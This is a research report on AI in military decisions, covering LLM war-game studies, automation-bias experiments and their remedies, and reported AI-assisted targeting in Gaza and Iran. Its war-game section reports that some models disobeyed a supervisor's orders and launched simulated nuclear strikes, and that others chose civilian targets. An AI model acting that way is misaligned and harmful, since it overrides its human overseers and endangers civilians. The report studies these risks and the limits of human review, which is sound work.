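The lack of real stakes is a weaker objection to war games with language models than to those with human players. A human player knows that nobody will die, which may encourage boldness. A language model receives text in both an exercise and a war, so the realism of the exercise depends on how similar the two texts are. Rivera and colleagues accept that their results depend on the instructions they gave the models, but they expect military users to provide goals and historical background too. That is a reasonable argument for testing models with goals, but it does not justify any particular set of goals.

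The games do not show a clear trend over time because they have changed along with the models. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in the 2024 games, and their successors did in Payne's, but nobody has tested both generations in the same crisis. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, in which stronger reasoning did not prevent catastrophic choices. Some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

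Models can also give bad advice below the nuclear level. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to test which targets they chose. All three selected civilian targets, which the laws of war forbid. Llama averaged 3.47 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. Drinkall's average value for expected civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped early would have made the models look safer. Drinkall does not claim that these public models predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. But the differences between them suggest that an armed force's choice of model is likely to affect how much risk to civilians its first draft of a plan contains.

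### Games in which people receive AI advice

Suppose a system recommends a needless threat in 20 per cent of crises, and leaders who would not otherwise have made one follow that advice 10 per cent of the time. The system then causes a needless threat in 2 per cent of crises. Games between models can help estimate the first number but not the second. The experiments with aircraft and drones measured how often people follow wrong advice on identifying objects, not on handling a rival government.

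Advice can also influence a leader who rejects it. A president who refuses a recommended nuclear threat may settle on an air strike that seems moderate by comparison. Gemini might instead restrain a leader who wanted to attack, since it recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions.

Testing these possibilities requires games in which some human teams receive AI advice and otherwise identical teams do not. Evidence from such games is scarce. Rautenbach called for this kind of experiment in 2025, observing that much of what people think they know about AI and nuclear crises rests on theory and historical analogy.

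Most games that mix people and AI give the machine a different role. In *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from the National Security Institute (NSI) at George Mason University, people played NATO members against a Russian side run by AI, which tests how people respond to a machine opponent. NSI's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared an AI version of the US National Security Council with a human one in a Taiwan Strait crisis. The AI council produced long lists that covered nearly every angle, including evacuation and public communications, while the human council concentrated on a few large decisions. A long list could remind a leader of something important or make it harder to notice. Finding out which would require a game in which a leader reads the list.

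Armed forces and intelligence agencies have begun to build tools for such games. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes a platform that can give each human player an AI assistant. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports on the centre's first AI-enabled war game, held in November 2025. The game was meant to find out whether people and AI can work together in such exercises, which is a different aim from measuring whether bad advice leads people to escalate.

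The expert teams in the Taiwan Strait game received no AI advice, but they had to decide how far to rely on an AI weapon. Lamparth and colleagues told some teams that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was less accurate, and they also varied how well its crew was trained. Neither difference significantly affected the teams' choices. This is a worrying sign for calibrated trust, and it contrasts with the war college officers' stated preference for precise systems. But with only 48 teams divided into groups, the game could have missed a moderate effect.

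A major reason the evidence is scarce is that these experiments need so many participants. Suppose 20 per cent of teams would escalate without AI advice and 40 per cent with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that doubling at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group. With teams as large as Lamparth's, one comparison would require more than 700 experts, and testing different qualities of advice or time limits would require more. Studies of individual players need fewer people, and *Black Box Warfare* recruited enough of them, but its participants judged strikes without facing a rival government that could strike back.

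## Tests of the remedies: practice with failures, second reviewers and screen design

Researchers have tried to reduce over-reliance by changing how people train, who checks their work and what appears on the screen. They tested mostly students, airline pilots, doctors and online volunteers, on tasks ranging from running simulated machinery to planning meals. None of the tasks included a rival government, so the results apply better to identifying targets than to judging an enemy's intentions.

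### Practice with a system that fails

Instructors can warn trainees that a system sometimes fails, or let them experience the failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey compared these approaches in a 2008 experiment in which 24 people controlled a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Some participants encountered false diagnoses during training, while the others only heard that the aid could be wrong. The researchers then recorded how much of the relevant evidence each person looked up before accepting a diagnosis.

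Trainees who had experienced failures checked significantly more. People who accepted a false diagnosis tended to have checked little. But the researchers reported only that the training improved checking, not that it reduced wrong repairs, and they cautioned that it might not remove the risk completely.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* describes a companion experiment on missed alarms. Engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated spacecraft, a task fairly close to watching an air-defence display. On an earlier day they had practised finding faults by hand. The researchers warned all of them that the diagnostic aid could fail, but only half practised with an aid that missed two faults out of ten. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth.

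In these small groups, 8 of the 10 students who had only heard the warning (80 per cent) overlooked that fault until the system reached a critical state, compared with 2 of the 11 who had practised with missed alarms (18 per cent). When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the gap had almost closed, at 22 and 18 per cent. The students who had only heard the warning had apparently learned from the first missed alarm what the others had learned in training. A missile-warning crew may not get a second chance, so training that helps only with the first failure would still be valuable.

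Practice with missed alarms did not reduce errors of commission. The aid's final diagnosis was false, and 74 per cent of the students ordered the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. The practice had taught students to watch the system when no alarm sounded, but not to question a diagnosis. In the experiments with false diagnoses, trainees checked diagnoses more carefully but did not watch the system more between alarms. People apparently learn to distrust the particular function that failed. Crews who practise only with targets that a system has missed may therefore remain just as likely to accept a civilian bus that the system has labelled a missile launcher.

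More checking helps but does not guarantee the right decision. On the earlier faults, students who later caught the false diagnosis had looked up 89 per cent of the relevant readings, against 49 per cent for those who accepted it. Yet a fifth of those who accepted it had just looked up everything they needed to prove it wrong. They may have misread the evidence, or they may have shown the strong form of automation bias and trusted the aid over the evidence.

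The students trained and took the test on the same day, so the experiment cannot show whether the lesson would last through six months of work with a reliable system. Another Berlin experiment gives some reason for hope. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey) varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and found that failures had stronger effects than good experiences. But a strong reaction to failure can lead to disuse. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes an experiment by Nourani and colleagues that varied the order in which people met a system's strengths and weaknesses. Those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors from over-reliance but underestimated what it could do. A training course would need to show trainees a system's strengths and weaknesses in roughly the proportions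 they will meet at work.

General experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In another study in the review, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists AI assessments of breast scans. When the assessments were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. If military analysts respond in the same way, years of reading satellite images would reduce the errors caused by wrong AI assessments but not eliminate them.

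### A second reviewer

A second person should catch some of the errors the first one misses. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) tested this with 144 students, of whom 48 flew a simulated aircraft alone and 96 flew in pairs. An automated aid told them when to respond to events, but it missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew the aid was fallible and that their gauges and maps were always right. In the pairs, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

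On average, crews missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. If one person follows about half the wrong instructions, two people who judge independently and can each stop the action should follow only about a quarter. An improvement that large would have been hard to miss with 48 crews of each kind, so the second student evidently did little independent checking.

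Each student may have left the checking to the other, or the arithmetic may have kept the co-pilot busy. Both could happen in a headquarters where a second officer must approve a target list while doing another job. The experiment did not test a reviewer who examines the evidence before seeing the machine's advice or the first person's answer. This should make the two judgments more independent, but it takes longer because the reviewer has to start from the beginning.

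Skitka and colleagues also compared three kinds of training. They told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and gave a third group both the order to check and an explanation of errors of omission and commission. Crews who heard the explanation followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, significantly fewer than the 3.84 followed by crews who were told only that they could check. Neither the order to check on its own nor the word "Verify" beside each instruction on the screen significantly reduced errors.

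Explaining the bias takes little effort, and in this experiment it prevented about a third of the errors of commission. But the crews who received the explanation still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions, and the explanation did not reduce omissions. A 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is too pessimistic if it means that training never helps, but no remedy in these experiments came close to eliminating the problem.

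### Holding people accountable

People might check more carefully if they expect to answer for their mistakes. In an experiment by Skitka and colleagues that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, participants made fewer errors of both kinds when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance, but not when they were held accountable for a separate tracking task.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. Only when they analysed the results afterwards did they find that pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

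Professional pilots already expect to answer for a crash, so another reminder may add little, and the same may be true of military officers. The experiment with the tracking task suggests that what people have to answer for matters more. A commander who judges analysts by how many targets they process gives them a reason to skip checks, even if the official rules also make them responsible for mistakes.

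Romeo and Conti's review includes a similar result from recruitment. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to choose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Telling participants about errors the system could make led them to check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

### Deciding first and forced pauses

Some designs try to make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three of them in a 15-minute online experiment with 199 participants. The task was about food, and among these studies it is one of the least like a military crisis. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose a substitute for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In the three designs, they answered before seeing the AI's suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. Other designs showed the suggestion and an explanation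 immediately, and in some trials people worked without AI.

The AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions. In those cases, people who were shown its suggestion straight away chose the same wrong ingredient to remove 64 per cent of the time. The three designs that encouraged thought reduced this to 48 per cent on average, with no significant difference between them. They also raised the share of correct choices from 8 to 27 per cent, but people without AI chose correctly 49 per cent of the time.

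Across all questions, however, the designs brought no overall gain.

| Correct choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Answer first, wait or click |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions with wrong advice | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions with right advice (calculated) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The last row follows from the other two. For immediate advice, it is (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) ÷ 0.75, or 0.72. By this estimate, the designs improved accuracy by 19 percentage points when the advice was wrong and reduced it by 5 points when the advice was right. The main side effect to expect is that people who resist bad advice may also reject more good advice. The 5-point drop illustrates this, though it could be due to chance.

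If those figures applied elsewhere, the designs would reduce total errors only if more than about 21 per cent of recommendations were wrong (5 ÷ (19 + 5) ≈ 0.21). With a system that was wrong 5 per cent of the time, they would cause more errors than they prevented, but would still be worthwhile if accepting a bad recommendation did more than five times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That could easily be true of a strike that might start a war, but may not be true of a warning that an attack is under way, because rejecting a correct warning can be deadlier than accepting a false one.

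Delay also uses up working time. The analyst in the earlier example received 480 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and a 30-second wait before each would take four of those hours. Waiting may be practical for a few grave decisions but not for every item in a busy targeting cell. The button imposes no fixed delay, but an analyst in a hurry could press it immediately every time.

Romeo and Conti found other evidence in favour of deciding before seeing the AI's advice. Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, and those who saw the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. Results from doctors were less clear. Cabitza and colleagues found that seeing the AI's advice first improved diagnoses overall but made doctors more likely to be misled when the advice was wrong. Doctors who decided first sometimes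 clung to their original answer, or trusted the AI too much after it had agreed with them.

In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, 40 people trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to study a problem before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the suggestion influenced them more when they had a short deadline after seeing it. A headquarters with only ten minutes might do better to use most of them to study the evidence before anyone opens the recommendation. In the aircraft test described earlier, West Point cadets always answered before seeing the advice, but no comparison group saw the advice first, so the experiment cannot show whether this order protected them.

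### Explanations and displayed confidence

Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations, which developers commonly offer as a cure for blind trust, are often not enough to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. In some studies they made over-reliance worse. Vered and colleagues found that explanations strengthened unwarranted trust, and Cecil and colleagues found that complicated ones overloaded people. Very simple explanations also misled psychiatrists choosing antidepressants.

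Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues tested heatmaps with 92 radiologists. Heatmaps are coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image that most influenced an AI system. They improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to promote over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. A targeting system that highlights part of a satellite image could have the same effect on an analyst.

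In a maze-solving experiment with 731 people, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped in some conditions. They theorize that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against the benefit, so an easy explanation is most useful when the task is hard. A fluent paragraph about an enemy commander's motives may be easy to read but is still hard to verify. Extra detail made the Israeli personnel described earlier more willing to approve AI-based strikes, but that does not show that their judgment improved.

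Buçinca and colleagues also showed the AI's confidence when it was uncertain, but found no significant advantage over an explanation alone. Exact information about reliability worked better in a written exercise from the same research programme as the crew experiment. Seventy students imagined an aircraft emergency in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. When the students knew how often each source was right, they usually followed the more reliable one and showed no general preference for the computer.

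This suggests that people often follow bad advice because they have not looked at the other evidence, rather than because they have dismissed it. Placing contrary evidence beside the recommendation could therefore help. But the students had reliable percentages for both sources, and forecasts of enemy intent do not come with such figures. Tatasciore and Loft ran a more realistic test, in which 160 undergraduates managed simulated missions with uncrewed vehicles. Feedback intended to improve the participants' trust did not help either.

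A more basic change is for the system to present evidence without recommending an action. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the healthy engine during a fire. Three-quarters obeyed, but only a quarter made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. A military system that only organised intelligence would leave more of the reasoning to the staff but save less time.

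### Questions and warnings from the machine

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two further designs. One is a "reflection machine", software that prompts people to examine a recommendation before they act on it. It might flag inconsistent data or prompt them to consider other explanations for the evidence. In a headquarters, it could prompt staff to check whether a radar on the target list also serves the enemy's nuclear warning network. Unlike most of the remedies above, such a prompt could reveal the danger of striking a correctly identified target.

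The proposal needs time for reflection, so it would be of little use to a crew with seconds to stop a missile. Officers might also learn to type routine answers. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that risk but think varied follow-up questions would reduce it. They also warn that a person and a language model could adapt to each other over long use until the questions became superficial. They argue that people are less likely to defer to a machine that asks questions than to one that states facts. However, a machine that asks about the danger of waiting but never about the danger of striking could still push a staff towards escalation.

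The other design, which they call a "defeater", warns that a particular recommendation may be unreliable and needs checking against other evidence. Good warnings could help analysts use their limited time much better. Suppose that 24 of the 480 recommendations in a shift are wrong, and that the analyst has time to check 96 properly. Checking 96 at random would catch about 5 of the errors. If the warnings flagged 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the sound ones, the analyst could check all of the roughly 65 flagged recommendations, including about 19 errors, with time to spare.

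These rates are invented, and an armed force would have to measure the real ones. The other 5 errors would carry no warning, and an analyst might take that as a sign of safety, as the students in the spacecraft experiment relied on the absence of an alarm. Jovchevski and colleagues cite early research suggesting that reflection tools can strengthen critical thinking, but present no trial of either design in a military headquarters.

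The final column of the table covers only the experiments described so far.

| Remedy | Effect found | Cost or side effect | Tested on military personnel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice with failures | More checking; fewer omissions at the first missed alarm; no fewer errors of commission after practice with missed alarms | Training time; possible distrust of a good system | No |
| Explaining automation bias | About a third fewer errors of commission; no change in omissions | A short lesson | No |
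| Order or on-screen prompt to check | No significant effect | Little, but may give false reassurance | No |
| Second reviewer | No improvement in student crews | More staff | No |
| Accountability | Fewer errors in one experiment; no significant effect on airline pilots | May encourage needless refusals | No |
| Answering first, waiting or clicking for advice | Wrong advice followed 48% of the time instead of 64%; no overall gain in accuracy | Time; possibly more rejection of good advice | Cadets answered first, but without a comparison group |
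| Explanations | Mixed; sometimes more over-reliance | Reading time; unwarranted trust | Yes, for willingness to approve strikes, but not for accuracy |
| Displayed confidence or reliability | No significant gain in the food test; sensible choices in a written exercise | Requires accurate figures | Cadets responded to descriptions of how well a system had been tested |
| Reflection machines and defeaters | Proposed, with little direct evidence | Time; routine answers; false or missing warnings | No |

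## Observation in war: AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Researchers have tested hardly any of those remedies on military personnel, and none in a war. Most of what outsiders know about human review in wartime comes from journalists, who rely on serving and former officers, official statements and a few leaked documents. They have reported most fully on Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026. Both wars involved the deadlines, fatigue and fear that experiments lack, but the armed forces have not published how many machine recommendations their reviewers rejected, or how many of those rejections were correct.

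### The Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli military used an AI system called the Gospel to search surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that resembled those known to belong to the enemy. The system recommended bombing targets to a human analyst, who decided whether to pass each one on to forces in the field. Once someone had accepted a target, another program, Fire Factory, calculated the munitions, assigned aircraft and proposed a schedule. Fire Factory cut the time needed to assemble an attack from hours to minutes, which left human review as one of the slower steps.

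In 2019, the Israeli military formed the division that uses the Gospel, after its air force had run out of targets in the 2014 Gaza war. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until 2023, said that the division produced 100 targets a day in the 2021 war, whereas analysts had once found 50 in a year. NPR, the US public broadcaster, reported that the software itself produced about 200 of the 1,500 targets that Israel struck in that war. At 100 targets a day, the total over the 11-day war would have been about 1,100. Kochavi was apparently describing the whole division, which employed hundreds of people, and their work may explain part of the speed that he credited to "the machine".

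The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a research group that favours close military ties with Israel, found that the Gospel's training data included examples of targets but not of non-targets, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. A system trained this way has little basis for learning what a harmless building looks like. The institute's support for Israel makes the criticism more credible, but it dates from after the 2021 war, and the institute's vice president hoped that the military had since fixed the problem.

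A second system, Lavender, was used to identify people. Six Israeli intelligence officers described it to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported their testimony in +972 Magazine in April 2024. The Guardian also reported it. The officers said the AI-powered database at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The military approved it for wide use after checking a sample of the list and finding about 90 per cent of it accurate. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and claimed to have had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

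If the sample was representative, a list of 37,000 would contain about 3,700 wrong entries. According to +972, officers used the 20 seconds mainly to check that the target was male. Since the list consisted of men, that check could catch a strike aimed at the wrong person in the family, but not one aimed at a man Lavender had wrongly listed.

The Israeli military denied that it used any AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the military described its rules, while the officers described what they had done when superiors were pressing for more targets. A force can require independent examination and still give analysts too much work to carry it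 out. But the six anonymous officers who chose to speak to reporters may not be typical, and they could not know how every other unit worked.

Later reporting focused more on the limits commanders had set. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike, far more than was usual in earlier wars. The Guardian had already reported that target files gave officers an estimate of how many civilians a strike on a private home would probably kill. Some of the Lavender officers also said the military used unguided bombs to attack junior militants at home because commanders did not want to use expensive bombs on unimportant people.

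A hypothetical example shows why the limits matter so much. Suppose forces bomb 100 men from a list that is 90 per cent accurate, and each bomb also kills five bystanders. The strikes kill 510 civilians: 500 bystanders and the 10 men listed by mistake. A perfect reviewer who stopped every mistaken strike would save those 10 men and 50 bystanders, about 12 per cent of the total. The other 450 civilians would still die in strikes that the reviewer correctly approved under the rules.

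One officer defended the use of Lavender by arguing that junior militants did not justify the time needed to identify each one carefully, so it was reasonable to accept the system's margin of error. The officer knew that the system made mistakes and chose speed over accuracy, which differs from automation bias. This choice may also explain why these accounts differ from the *Black Box Warfare* experiments, in which Israeli personnel were wary of AI recommendations that threatened many civilians. Participants in the experiments decided for themselves whether to approve a strike, whereas commanders in Gaza had already told officers how many deaths were acceptable.

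Israeli forces also used AI before any analyst saw the data. In 2026 the newspaper Haaretz obtained military documents about software installed on Israel's Hermes drones. The software detects and classifies targets during flight and determines whether to relay the information to a command centre. Analysts can question only what the drone sends them, so they could miss a group of civilians walking towards a building that Israel is about to bomb if the software did not relay that information.

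### The Maven Smart System in Iran

US Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System to run its part of the Iran campaign. Maven, built by the company Palantir, searches data from satellites, drones, other sensors and social media for people and objects of interest. It also gives staff access to Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Department of Defense over limits on the model's use. According to the Brennan Center, a US legal research institute, the military reportedly used AI to recommend, pinpoint and rank targets, and to evaluate whether attacking them would be legal. Staff also used Claude to simulate battlefield scenarios.

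Kane and Chaudhry write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that the command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data that US forces carried out 13,000 strikes in 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, gives a figure of 13,500 strikes and says Maven supported almost all of them.

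Kane and Chaudhry use the figure of 1,000 for targets that staff generated with the system, whereas O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the same period. If the system proposed 1,000 targets and forces struck 1,000, the reviewers refused almost none, but if it proposed 3,000, they refused or postponed two-thirds. The command has not published figures that would show which is closer to the truth.

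Officials insist that people approved every strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in a March 2026 post that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", a line Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* describes the steps: analysts verify the intelligence, lawyers review the target and a commander decides. The piece defends this procedure and contains no record of how long any step took.

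The rank of the approving commander may have changed too. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. A junior commander may know the local situation better than a general does but is less likely to know how a strike would look to another government.

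### How much time a reviewer had

The time available to check each target depends on the number of review teams as well as the number of targets. Critics often cite the tempo in Iran as proof that nobody could have checked the targets. At 1,000 targets a day, a single team reviewing them all in turn would have about 86 seconds for each. If 20 teams worked in parallel around the clock, each would receive 50 targets a day and could spend about 29 minutes on each.

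| | Per day | One every | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours | 1,000 targets | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Iran, average over 38 days | 342 strikes | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
| Highest daily capacity reported for Maven | 5,000 targets | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Gaza, December 2023 | 250 targets | 5 minutes 46 seconds | 115 minutes |

The 5,000 comes from a book on Project Maven that Kane and Chaudhry cite, and the Gaza figure is the highest daily rate that the Israeli military gave NPR. Gaza had the slowest tempo in the table, yet an officer there reported reviews of 20 seconds. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the officer was approving names on a list and the 250 were targets struck. Still, the time available for each review depends on the number of reviewers as well as the tempo of strikes, so a slower campaign can have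 hastier reviews.

The figure of 20 teams is hypothetical. Suppose that a proper review takes an analyst 30 minutes, a lawyer 10 and a commander 2. Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would then require 21 analysts, 7 lawyers and 2 commanders on duty at all times, or about 90 people in three shifts. A large headquarters could supply them. With only 20 people, each working alone for eight hours a day, it would have less than ten minutes per target for the analyst's, lawyer's and commander's work combined. The Army corps did the work of 2,000 people with about 20, but in a demonstration, not in this war.

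An average across the staff can also hide a shortage at one step. A headquarters with 21 analysts and a single commander would give each target half an hour of analysis but only 86 seconds of the commander's attention. Strikes also come in waves, so the time per target on the busiest night is shorter than the daily average. But planners often study fixed sites such as air bases for months before a war, so some of the first day's targets may have had a long peacetime review. Such a review protects civilians only if someone checks the target again before the strike.

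The available evidence on staffing is discouraging, but it concerns specialists more than the analysts and lawyers who review each target. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one. If such a team tried to look at 1,000 targets in an eight-hour day, ten people dividing the work would have nearly five minutes per target, while one person would have 29 seconds. In 2025 the administration also ended a wider programme that, according to Allam, called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, the month the war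 began.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, and early news reports put the number at 175 or more.

In March The New York Times reported that Pentagon investigators had preliminarily concluded that US forces were responsible for the strike on a school in Iran. The Pentagon began a further investigation that month and interviewed service members involved in the strike. In July The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that the Pentagon had not released the results and had delayed a related review of the intelligence. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility,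 according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The results of the investigation were still secret in late November.

News organisations have attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Bloomberg went further, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. He had long since left the military, so this is an informed guess about how the command works.

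| Claim | Basis | Standing in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | Preliminary Pentagon conclusion, unnamed US officials, UN mission | Well supported, but the Pentagon has published no findings |
| Old intelligence contributed | News reports | Plausible and widely reported, with no published findings |
| Someone ignored a warning | News reports | Alleged |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg, as relayed by EconoTimes | Alleged |
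| A person approved the strike | Cooper's general assurance, Petraeus's belief | Likely, but with no public record of the decision |
| Reviewers trusted the AI too much | News reports | Alleged |

The UN mission also found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. This finding concerns the attack and those responsible for it, and does not establish what the software did. Just Security, a US law and policy journal, noted in April that the extent of AI's contribution was not yet clear. It remains unclear because the inquiry has not been published.

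Old data alone could have caused the strike. In 1999, NATO planners mistakenly targeted the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of outdated maps and databases, without using AI. Maven could have made such an error more likely by quickly moving an old entry to the top of a list, where it would have looked as current as the entries around it. Maven could also have had no effect, if planners had put the site on a target list years earlier. To determine whether Maven contributed, investigators would need to know when the site entered the list, which date the reviewers saw beside it, and whether anyone opened a recent satellite image.

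The source of the error also determines which kind of human review could have caught it. A recommendation will match the database that produced it, no matter how many reviewers compare the two. Only evidence from elsewhere, such as a new photograph of the playground or a call to someone who knew the town, could have exposed the mistake. If someone had such evidence and dismissed it, as the reports of ignored warnings suggest, the failure was more fully a human one, whether or not trust in the software was the reason.

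Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. This could work well if the second system uses newer, separate data, because software can compare thousands of entries with recent images and flag buildings that have changed use. If it draws on the old database, it adds another approval without any new information. It could also make reviewers less careful, because a machine would already have checked the target.

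### The hearing of 16 September 2026

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. They argued that people have less time to intervene now that AI helps to identify and recommend targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern also applies to software that only advises.

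This was apparently the hearing on military AI held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the House of Representatives. The hearing notice lists five witnesses, none of them a Pentagon official or serving commander. Two came from the campaigning organisations Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch. The others were Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

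The critics differ over whether better review would be enough. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for more than a decade to keep meaningful human control over decisions about force, and its briefing *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) applies that demand to software that helps decide whom to target and how much civilian harm to expect. Better review would satisfy that demand, but not the one in Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026). The statement, which the commission entered in its record, calls on companies and states to stop supplying AI for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it.

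Feldstein made a more detailed case in a November interview with O'Connor. He argued that operators have very little time to examine the intelligence behind each target, so mistakes will follow. He also argued that a single design flaw can have outsized effects because the software does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. This second risk does not depend on the pace of operations. A fault in how Maven handles old records could affect every headquarters that uses it, not just the targets handled by one careless analyst.

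Military leaders have made the opposing case. Joseph Votel, a retired general and former head of Central Command, favours AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. Task & Purpose, a military news site, also quotes David Deptula, who planned the coalition's air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War and sees the main question as whether AI assists the people who run the kill chain or replaces them. Lee (2026), in *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that the United States had to "stay ahead" and included targeting among the areas where AI gives an advantage.

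Votel's argument has force, because intelligence cannot help protect a school if nobody has time to read it. But it supports using AI to find evidence, including evidence against a strike, more than it supports striking faster. Deptula's distinction is clear in principle but hard to apply when commanders are busy. A commander formally keeps control whether approving a target takes 86 seconds or an hour. The disagreement therefore depends largely on what reviewers did with the time they had, which neither side has published.

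Congress could ask for it, but members have struggled to get even basic information. In March, NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the leaders of the House's defence committee did not know how the military was using AI against Iran. Democratic members wrote to Hegseth to ask whether Maven had identified the Minab school as a target and whether a person had verified it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews the bills on military AI that some legislators have since proposed.

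### The missing comparison

Civilian deaths in an AI-assisted strike do not show how many civilians would have died without AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, which is a fair challenge to those who claim it did. The rise described in the article's title is weaker evidence that Maven caused deaths, because the intensity and location of the fighting and the rules for opening fire also affect how many civilians die.

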